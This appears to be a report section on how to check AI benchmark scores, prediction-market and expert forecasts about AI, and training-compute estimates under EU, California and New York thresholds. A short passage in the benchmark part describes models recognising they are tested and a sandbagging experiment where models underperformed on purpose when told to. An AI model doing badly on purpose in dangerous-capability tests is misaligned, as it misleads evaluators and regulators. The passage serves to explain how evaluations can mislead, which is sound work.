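The choice of tests still matters, even though nobody sets the weights. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A collection with more coding tests would therefore favour Claude. Many of the scores also come from outside sources that used different harnesses.

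Epoch AI publishes a lower and an upper bound for each model, which anyone quoting the index can include. In the 2025 paper, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other while the best score was rising by 0.55 units a year, so roughly four months of progress separated first place from tenth. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, and the longest lead since then lasted a little over three months.

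### Ranking a service that runs two models

Claude Fable 5 posed a new problem for rankings in June because some of its answers came from a fallback model, Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis counted those answers and ranked Fable 5 first with 64.9 points, nearly 5 ahead of GPT-5.5. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone.

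These choices changed some scores very little and others a lot. Vals AI's overall score for Fable 5 was 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% without it. On GPQA Diamond, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% without the fallback, and the model's rank fell from 2nd to 94th. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Fable 5 either way, by 23.8% to 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 did alone and by 24.0% to 22.0% with the diverted tasks included.

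The argument for counting the fallback is that users of Anthropic's apps got the same mixture of models. The Batch's article replies that Anthropic can retune the filters at any time, so the system that was scored can change. The ranking also credits one model with another's work. As a rough estimate, if every task counted equally and Opus 4.8 solved 60% of the 8% it received, it supplied about 5 of the 64.9 points, as much as the lead over GPT-5.5. A model whose developer offered no fallback would have scored zero on questions it refused.

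For someone choosing a product, the blended score is more useful, as long as the label includes both models. Artificial Analysis put "with Opus 4.8 fallback" next to the name, but a headline that shortens this to "Fable 5 is number one" leaves out the fallback model. By 16 June, Fable 5 was unavailable. Artificial Analysis (2026) still listed it first, but noted this and named Opus 4.8 as the best model people could use.

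### Scores that understate ability

Fable 5 scored 55.56% on GPQA Diamond, behind 93 other models. Most of the points it lost were for refusals, so the score does not mean that it knew less science than those models. Other scores are too low because the tester failed to get the model's best work out of it, a problem researchers call weak elicitation.

When scores for the same model differ, the cause is often mundane. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that its model's score on tau-bench, a test with simulated customers, differed by 23 percentage points between MiniMax's own method of connecting to the model and the standard one. Epoch AI tested several open models through the companies that host them. Some hosts rejected requests or cut answers short, and Epoch AI deliberately counted these as failures to measure their effect. One host never received the setting for how hard the model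 should think, so a model with three levels of effort performed the same at all three. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosts, paid for the tests on its platform.

Hosts also served a newer model noticeably worse than established ones, which Epoch AI says fits a pattern of early bugs that hosts fix over time. Third-party scores from an open model's first week, when most of the press coverage appears, may therefore be too low. The developer's own score may be too high for the usual reasons, so a reporter can give both.

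Faulty answer keys also lower scores. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. In September, Artificial Analysis corrected errors in one test's answer key and changed the grading of another so that slow but correct programs no longer counted as wrong.

A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI published reasoning from SWE-bench Verified in which GPT-5.2 worked out how its answer would be graded: "Hidden tests will check new behavior". This probably does little harm on a coding test, but it could matter a great deal on a test of dangerous abilities if a model recognised the test and did badly on purpose. Models in the 2024 sandbagging experiment did so when told to.

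Whether a score is more likely to be too high or too low therefore depends on what it is for. When a developer advertises a high coding score, the main worries are leaked answers and a favourable harness. When an evaluator reports that a model can't help with a cyberattack, the score is a minimum estimate of the model's ability, and an official should ask how many harnesses the testers tried, how they counted refusals and whether they read the model's reasoning for signs that it recognised the test.

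## Checking a forecast aggregate

Another tester can check a benchmark score by rerunning the test, but a forecast aggregate describes something that hasn't happened yet. A reader who sees that Google has a 97% chance of having the best AI model, or sees a date for human-level AI, mainly has to check who made the predictions, what has to happen for them to come true, and what it would cost to shift the figure.

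### How many views become one number

Metaculus is a forecasting site where anyone can register and give a probability or a date. Its headline figure is the median, or middle, forecast, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily. Suppose five people put an event at 10%, 20%, 20%, 60% and 90%. The average is 40% but the median is 20%, and the median stays at 20% if the last person switches to 99%. One user trying to move the median can therefore do little unless the question has only a handful of forecasters.

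Metaculus rewards accuracy mostly with points, and calculates them with logarithms. Someone who states a probability r scores in proportion to ln(r) if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. A person who really believes the chance is p can therefore expect

p × ln(r) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − r),

which is highest when r = p, so honesty pays best. Prizes for the top places weaken this incentive, because someone far behind may do better with an extreme answer.

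The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions computer scientists, economists, people from AI companies and others, and reports the median answer. The institute chooses the panelists, so outsiders can't join in large numbers to sway the result, but the answers depend on whom it invited. Panelists also risk little on questions about 2030 or later, since nobody can score their answers for years.

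Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi reward profit and weight traders by how much they stake. A trader who stakes $50,000 counts as much as a thousand who stake $50 each.

| Kind | What produces the number | How someone could distort it | What to look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open site (Metaculus) | Median, with recent forecasts counting more | Many accounts | Number of forecasters, and when they last updated |
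| Expert panel (LEAP) | Median of chosen experts | Choice of experts and questions | Who is on the panel, and how far apart the answers are |
| Prediction market (Polymarket, Kalshi) | Price at which traders deal | Money, or tampering with the event or the source that settles it | Money in standing offers, and the resolution rule |

A market price can also differ from the traders' average opinion. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) cites a 2006 proof by the economist Charles Manski that a price equals the probability only under assumptions that need not hold. Suppose every trader stakes the same sum, and buys Yes if they think the event is more likely than the price implies and No otherwise. The number of Yes and No shares must match, so the fraction of traders buying Yes must equal the price. At 60 cents, 60% of the traders think the chance is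 above 60%, and the rest think it is lower. Their average belief could be anywhere from 36% to 84%. For a price p, the limits are p² and 2p − p². At 97 cents they are 94% and 99.9%, so the problem matters most for prices in the middle.

### What has to happen

On 24 November, Polymarket traders gave Google a 97.25% chance of having the "best AI model" at the end of the month and Anthropic 1.45%, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). DeFi Rate also publishes sign-up codes for Polymarket and another exchange, so it has a reason to make these markets look interesting, though anyone can check the price.

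The resolution rule, the text that fixes which source and which moment decide the bet, gives "best" a narrow meaning. For the December market, Polymarket's works like this:

1. At noon Eastern time on 31 December, open Arena's text ranking with style control off, and ignore models marked "AutoEval".
2. Find the company whose model has the top rank.
3. If companies tie, compare the Arena scores, including the decimals that Arena rounds away.
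4. If they still tie, the company whose name comes first in the alphabet wins.

Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, reproduces the January 2026 rule, which used alphabetical order as the first tiebreaker when scores were tied. Anthropic would have beaten Google in a tie, and Google would have beaten xAI. The rule is sensible for making sure that a bet always pays somebody, though it is a strange way to pick the best AI model.

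The 97% was therefore a forecast of who would top one table at one moment, not of which model writes better software. Arena's default ranking has style control on, so a reader who checks the site sees a different table from the one that settles the bet. On 24 November Google held the first three places, with 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523 points. It would have kept the lead even if its top model had dropped out, which helps explain why the price was so high with six days to go.

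In Kalshi's version, traders bet on which model will lead, not which company, and Kalshi checks the ranking two hours earlier. In October, Google won on Polymarket while all three models Kalshi had listed lost. Adding up Kalshi's prices for the Claude models doesn't give Anthropic's chance of winning, because Anthropic could win with a model Kalshi never listed.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that a Kalshi employee decides how to apply a market's rule, while Polymarket relies on a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency, in which the losing side forfeits its stake to the winners. One Kalshi market was on the size of the Oscars audience. The New York Times published a preliminary figure and then a higher one the next day. Kalshi settled on the first because its rule required only that a major news source publish a number, so traders who had predicted the true audience lost.

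A rule that names a single source also gives people a reason to tamper with it. Polymarket once used maps from the Institute for the Study of War to settle a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. Hours before the deadline, the map showed a Russian advance that hadn't happened, and Polymarket paid out on Yes. The institute later called the change unapproved and dismissed a staff member. The AI markets use Arena in the same way, and very few votes can decide a close lead there.

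A prediction market is easier to manipulate when its outcome depends on a number checked at one fixed moment. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examined a Polymarket contract that paid according to an asset's price at a set time. The suspected manipulators made $8.2 million in the rounds they appeared to have manipulated and broke even in the others. After Polymarket switched to an averaged price this summer, the signs of manipulation largely disappeared. This evidence comes from one contract over two months, but a weekly average of Arena's ranking would presumably be harder to rig than the single check that the AI markets use.

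### How much money stands behind a price

In June 2026 Struct showed a Polymarket contract on whether any model would reach 1,540 points on Arena by 30 September. Fifty-five traders had exchanged about $3,000. The contract's liquidity, roughly the money in standing offers that other traders can accept, was $1,012.

Thirteen of the latest 25 trades were worth $6.25 or less. The price of Yes fell from 19 cents four days before the snapshot to under 10 cents two days before it. A headline saying traders had halved the odds of an AI breakthrough would have been defensible, even though they exchanged only about $62 in total over those days. The question was also fragile because measurement error could have decided the outcome. On 24 November, eight weeks after the deadline, Arena's leader had 1,539 points, one short of the target and well within the margin of error.

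On Polymarket, the cost of moving a price is the cost of buying every offer that stands in the way. Manifold, a smaller site that runs mainly on play money, uses a formula instead, which makes the cost easy to calculate. A pool holds y Yes shares and n No shares, and the price of Yes is n / (n + y). A buyer's money adds equal numbers of both kinds of share to the pool, and the buyer takes out Yes shares until y × n is back at its old value. Raising the price to a new level p therefore costs

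√(n × y × p / (1 − p)) − n.

In a market with 1,000 Yes and 1,000 No shares, where each winning share pays a dollar, a buyer can move the price from 50% to 55% by spending about $106 on 201 Yes shares. If the true chance is still 50%, those shares are worth about $100, so the buyer's expected loss is only about $5. The sum needed to move a market therefore overstates the cost of manipulating it, because the manipulator can expect to get much of that money back.

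Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, used 173.7 million trades to estimate the cost of moving a contract's price by five points. They measured how far each contract's price usually moved per dollar of net buying, then calculated the amount associated with a five-point move. The median was $21,773 overall, $110,183 for sport, and $8,144 for technology, the category closest to AI. These figures are rough because only 43% of the contracts showed a clear link between net buying and price.

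Ibrahim and Zaki also searched 6,990 news articles for quoted odds. Reporters cited only about 1.4% of sudden price moves within a week, and they favoured markets that were already prominent. A five-point move cost $5,171 and had a 0.55% chance of being cited in the least prominent fifth of markets, compared with $56,927 and 6.93% in the most prominent fifth. Dividing the cost by the chance of citation gives between $0.7 million and $1 million per cited move at every level of prominence.

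That is reassuring only if manipulators pick their markets at random. A manipulator who knows that a broadcaster with a Kalshi or Polymarket deal quotes a certain price every week can count on the citation and pays only to move the price. Ibrahim and Zaki add that their figures don't subtract what the manipulator can get back by selling the shares afterwards. An AI company could easily afford $8,144 to look like the favourite for a day.

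Trading volume is a poor substitute for liquidity. One contract in Polymarket's January "best AI model" market had 2,909 traders and $1 million of volume. Near the end, one person paid $896 for No shares at 99.9 cents, for a possible gain of 90 cents. Such trades add a lot to volume but almost no information to the price. Kalshi counts each contract as $1 of volume, even if it sold for a cent, so adding its volume to Polymarket's, as DeFi Rate does, mixes two measures.

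### Pushing a price and keeping it there

Many economists have argued that markets correct manipulation quickly because other traders can profit from a false price. Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested this in a laboratory in 2006. They gave some traders a private incentive to raise the price of an asset whose value the group could work out by pooling its clues. These traders bid higher, but prices were as accurate as in markets without them, because the other traders allowed for the bias when deciding which offers to accept.

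*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a manipulator who cares about profit but also bears a loss proportional to the square of the distance between the price and a private target. The other traders don't know the target, but they know its average and discount for it, so the average target has no effect on prices. Greater uncertainty about the target can even make prices more accurate. The reason, according to *Rah Price Manipulators* on Overcoming Bias, is that manipulators trade without regard to the truth, so they lose money to people who know it. The more they are likely to lose, the more others can earn by finding out the truth.

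The argument depends on other traders suspecting manipulation, having money to bet against it and being able to discover the truth. We can't safely assume any of these in a market with $1,012 of liquidity, where a week of research might earn somebody $50. Laboratory results also changed when the manipulators were stronger. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) found that well-funded traders who cared only about misleading observers could make a market useless.

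The best field evidence comes from *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025). Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI, to three groups. In the first group they bought Yes shares until the price rose five points, in the second they bought No shares until it fell five points, and in the third they did nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

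The gap between the Yes and No groups was 10 points at the start, about 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Other traders had therefore undone less than half of the change after two months. In markets that also existed on Metaculus, 47% of the gap had closed after a week, compared with 23% in other markets, although that difference could be due to chance. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, 56 on average, 37% had closed. The 1,540-point market had a similar number of traders, 55.

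Rasooly and Rozzi explain the persistence partly by learning. Traders with no other source of estimates treat the price as evidence, so a false price changes what they believe. In the paper's simulations, the price never recovered if traders relied on it completely. This is a particular worry for AI, where many questions have no polls or official statistics.

The experiment has limits. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move, and Manifold's users played for charity donations and status. A follow-up on 110 markets that paid in money equivalent to dollars gave similar results, though prices seemed to recover faster. The researchers spent an average of $15.72 per market. Nobody has repeated the test on a market with millions of dollars in it.

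Suspecting manipulation can also do harm. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, had people play managers who based decisions on market prices. When the managers suspected manipulation, they made worse decisions even if there was none, because they ignored good information. An official who dismisses every market price for fear of manipulation would be making the same mistake.

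### Trading on inside knowledge

A sudden jump in a price can come from manipulation or from someone trading on private information. In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, The Information reported. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* cites a Wired report that OpenAI fired an employee over trades on prediction markets. It also describes 13 accounts, all opened within 40 hours of the launch of OpenAI's browser, that bet $309,486 on the launch date.

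Suppose a contract on a model's release this week trades at 40 cents. An employee who knows the release date buys 10,000 shares at an average of 50 cents, which pushes the price to 60 cents. The model comes out and the shares pay $10,000. The employee's $5,000 profit comes from the people who sold the shares, who had no way to know they were trading with an insider. People who only read the price get a better forecast. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The rise in price improves it from 0.36 to 0.16.

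For this reason Macey and Enriques would leave alone traders who got their information lawfully and have regulators concentrate on manipulation. They would ban contracts on events that a trader can easily influence, much as the law bars people from insuring a stranger's life. A model's release date seems to be such an event, since an employee with a say in the schedule could bet on a date and then arrange for the release to happen on it.

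Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, give more weight to the losers. They screened over 93,000 Polymarket markets for unusually large, well-timed and profitable bets, and found 210,718 suspicious trader-market pairs. These bets won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million more than chance would predict. Some of the high win rate comes from selecting bets partly for their profit. Mitts and Ofir also acknowledge that they can't rule out coincidence without knowing what the traders knew.

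Informed trading may not always improve the accuracy of prediction markets. City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, by a co-author of the research it describes, credits their accuracy to an informed minority, not the crowd. But *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found larger forecast errors in markets with more "toxic" trading, meaning orders that tend to come from better-informed people. Ordinary traders may withdraw when they fear insiders, or insiders may be drawn to events that are hard to predict.

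Insiders make a prediction market more accurate mostly on questions whose answer somebody already knows, such as whether a company will release a model next week. A jump in the price on such a question is a good reason to call the company. No employee knows when AI will match human ability, so a market on that question has no insiders to correct it.

### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Macey and Enriques summarise evidence that prediction markets are reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time. The best-known exception is that unlikely events are overpriced. In a study of more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts, cheap ones won substantially less often than their prices implied. Long waits may contribute. A trader who buys No at 97 cents and waits a year earns about 3% at most, so few people bother to correct a Yes price that should be 1 cent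 instead of 3. A market price of 3% on something dramatic happening in AI next year may therefore mean very little.

The record of the "best AI model" markets makes them look better at forecasting than they are. Google won on Polymarket every month from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic from February to September, and Google again in October. Someone who always named the previous month's winner would have been right 12 times out of 14. A market that gives the current leader 90% deserves credit only if traders also anticipated the two changes, which can be checked using prices from a few weeks before each change.

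Forecasts of what AI would be able to do have more often been too low than too high. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score AI would reach by mid-2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected 12.7%, and the actual figure was 50.3%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Domain experts put the chance at 8.6%, and people with excellent forecasting records put it at 2.3%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced such a result in July 2025. Cotra's forecasts fit this pattern.

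Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Steinhardt's group expected image classifiers to become resistant to tampered pictures faster than they did. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year. No model had reached that by the following February, and the faulty problems OpenAI found in the benchmark suggest that perhaps none could have done so legitimately.

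Adding more forecasters doesn't necessarily help, because they read the same papers and make the same mistakes. If each person's error has a standard deviation s, and any two people's errors have a correlation c, the standard deviation of the average error is

s × √(c + (1 − c) / n)

for n people. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters bring the error down to 0.74s and 300 bring it only to 0.71s. A large panel gives a good picture of what experts think, but its size says little about how close they are to the truth.

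### One question, several dates for AGI

Forecast dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most mental work, depend heavily on the question asked. Metaculus has two well-known AGI questions. For "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass a Turing test, do well on a language puzzle and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game, Montezuma's Revenge. The stronger version also requires it to pass a longer and tougher Turing test, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car. The forecast dates for the two have been several years apart, and a headline about when Metaculus predicts AGI could refer to either.

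*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, asked about full automation in two ways. One group estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and its combined forecast reached a 50% chance by 2047. Another group estimated when machines could take over every occupation, and its combined forecast reached 50% only by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the difference in wording added 69 years.

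Forecasts for AGI can give different dates depending on how the question defines it, so someone who wants to hurry or calm the public can choose the date that suits them and still report it accurately. Before repeating a date, a reporter should read the full text of the question and see whether it requires a robot, a particular test or a lower cost than human labour. The date is also usually a median, so the forecast gives an even chance that AGI comes later or never. If the 25% and 75% points are available, they are more useful than the median, because they are often decades apart.

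## Checking a compute estimate

Unlike a forecast, an estimate of a model's training compute can be checked once training ends, but often only the developer knows the true figure. Outsiders estimate it from whatever clues they have, and their estimates are often too rough to show which side of a legal threshold a model is on.

### Counting chips or counting tokens

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

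training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches on average. Suppose a developer trained a model for 90 days on 20,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), takes an H100's peak speed to be 989 trillion operations a second. At 35% utilisation, the total is

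20,000 × (90 × 86,400) × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Outsiders seldom know any of these figures exactly. If the developer could have used 15,000 to 30,000 chips for 60 to 120 days at 25% to 50% utilisation, the total could be anywhere from 2 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26, so a threshold of 10^26 falls inside the range. Both ends assume that all three guesses are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the combined 90% range shrinks to about 3.0 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^25, and its upper end is just under the threshold. A reporter given such a range should ask how the estimator combined the guesses.

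The other method uses the model's design:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it reads. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The Commission multiplies these six operations by a model's 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens to get 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

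The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those belong in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate should be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, 18 times too high and well above the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

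When a developer has published enough detail, Epoch AI prefers to count operations, because that avoids guessing the utilisation. V3's chips, for example, ran at only about 23% of their peak speed, below the usual range for large runs. An outsider who knew the chips and the dates but assumed 40% would have overestimated V3's compute by nearly 80%.

### Models whose makers publish little

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the group's public database at more than 3,700 models. For many of the best-known ones, the developer has published neither the design nor the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes what the group does then:

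1. Collect benchmark scores for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit a curve that links scores to compute.
3. Take the scores of the undisclosed model and read off the compute that would normally produce them.
4. Combine the result with anything known about the chips the developer had.

An estimate made this way inherits the faults of the benchmarks, so it comes out too high if a developer trained on the test questions. It also comes out too high for a developer with unusually efficient methods, which is why Epoch AI limits the comparison to similarly efficient models where it can. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects scores, since the reasoning would be circular.

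Epoch AI labels its entries by how far off they could be, with 90% confidence. The table applies each label to an estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Label | Margin | Range for 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^27 |

Even Epoch AI's best confidence label wouldn't be enough to show whether this model passed 10^26 operations. Epoch AI labels GPT-4's entry Speculative because it had to rely on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Each label reflects the least certain of three figures (compute, parameters and amount of data), so the compute figure may be more reliable than its label suggests.

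Readers can check one estimate directly against a later disclosure. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. It made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and is rewarded for good ones. DeepSeek didn't publish the cost at the time. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* multiplied about 8,000 training steps by 1,024 questions per step, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer, which gives about 2 trillion tokens. It estimated that this took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and cost roughly $1 million. Epoch AI guessed the numbers of questions and answers from DeepSeek's earlier work, and warned that these guesses could make the estimate too high by a factor of two.

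DeepSeek later published the real figure in *Nature*. According to Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek*, it was $294,000, on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about 12 days of training. Epoch AI's estimate was more than three times too high. Epoch AI had said the estimate was equally likely to be too high or too low, and one case is too little to judge its record, but errors this large are normal in estimates with one or two guessed inputs.

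### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the training in hours of H800 use and prices them at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

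Right after the total, DeepSeek notes that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and isn't what DeepSeek paid for its chips. Even for the final run, the figure depends on the assumed rental price. The same chip-hours would cost $4.2 million at $1.50 an hour and $8.4 million at $3.

The figure had been public for about a month when DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. News stories reported that DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6 million, and compared this with the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars American companies were spending. Many applied the figure to R1, although it was for V3. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, which took almost $600 billion off the company's value, a record one-day loss for an American company. The cost figure was only one reason investors had to worry.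 R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks and cost users $2.20 per million tokens of output instead of $60, though Epoch AI thinks most of that difference came from OpenAI's profit margin.

The published details support DeepSeek's reported costs, which some people concluded were a lie. At their fastest setting, 2,048 H800 chips could perform at most 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 55 days. Training V3 needed 3.3 × 10^24, hence the 23% utilisation. If DeepSeek had reported a fifth as many chip-hours, utilisation would have been more than 110%, which is impossible. Epoch AI found the reported hours high, if anything, for this kind of model. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own formulas to calculate 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million. Outsiders still cannot verify the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek reported, although a standard rule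 of thumb for a model of that size gives a similar 13.4 trillion.

V3 took little compute to train for a model of its ability. Llama 3 70B, a Meta model from earlier in 2024, took about twice as much and did much worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI credits V3's design for most of the difference. The mistake was to compare the cost of one training run with a company's whole budget. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* made the same mistake months later, in a headline that compared R1's training cost with big tech's "massive AI spending". *LLMs4All* (2025) compares V3's $5.6 million with $50–100 million for GPT-4. This comparison is fairer because both figures are for training, but GPT-4's is an estimate and the model was 21 months older.

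Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much R&D compute spending the cost of a final run usually leaves out. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research spending on compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January. Final training runs took 22.6% of it at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with an earlier estimate of 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, the compute behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. That range is rough, since the shares come from other companies and have wide margins of error.

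Staff costs come on top of compute costs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that computing hardware made up 47–65% of the cost of developing the models it studied, and energy only 2–6%. Most of the rest went to researchers.

### Thresholds in late 2026

As of December 2026, the European Union and California have compute thresholds in force, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

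| Law | Threshold | Status | What else matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | The Commission can also name models below the line |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 | The heaviest duties need annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | From January 2027 | The same revenue test |

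The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can contest the presumption but bears the burden of proof. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

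The EU may change its compute threshold. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

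New York's rules are easy to misreport because lawmakers rewrote them. The first version combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and the final one adopts California's definition of a covered model. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the $500 million revenue test replaced the compute-cost test. Articles from before the rewrite give the old $100 million figure.

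A threshold in the news may also be only a proposal. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* covers a dispute over a possible US federal rule. Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that the threshold would apply to small developers, since the leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP.

### What a developer can leave out

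A threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations means little without a rule for what to count. The European Commission asks developers to count all compute that contributed to a model's abilities, with some exceptions.

| Counts toward the EU threshold | Need not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
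| Training other models whose parameters went into this one | Training a parent model used for distillation |
| | Failed experiments and exploratory research |
| | Training the reward models used to grade answers |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model writes. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, unless the developer publishes the data. It makes this exception because nobody can reliably tell published synthetic text from other public text, but the exception also lets a developer lower its count by releasing a dataset.

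In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the answers of a large "teacher". Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The teacher then writes a trillion tokens of private training text, which takes 10^24 FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. Finally, the developer trains a student with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's official total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, under the EU threshold, although much of its ability comes from a teacher trained with nine times the threshold. The Commission can still designate the student because of its abilities. It also treats a model as on the market if the developer uses it internally for work essential to a product, which could cover the teacher, depending on how the developer uses it.

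DeepSeek's V3 learned some of its reasoning from an early model in the R1 series, and DeepSeek's table has no line for training that model. The teacher model can also belong to another company. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. A count of MiniMax's compute wouldn't include the compute Anthropic used to train Claude. People also suspected that R1 had learned from OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek denied. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the AI researcher Lewis Tunstall says he can't rule it out but thinks DeepSeek's own method was probably good enough without it.

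**Reinforcement learning.** Until late 2024, developers usually spent about 100 times as much compute on the main training run as on later training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new reinforcement learning methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the compute in the main run. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better at coding and search.

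The Commission's annex has no specific rule for the compute used to generate a model's answers during reinforcement learning, though its general principle suggests that this compute counts. It is also hard for outsiders to estimate, because chips run far below their top speed while a model generates answers. For this kind of training, Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. At the midpoints of these ranges, the main text's assumption gives more than twice as much compute for the same chip-hours.

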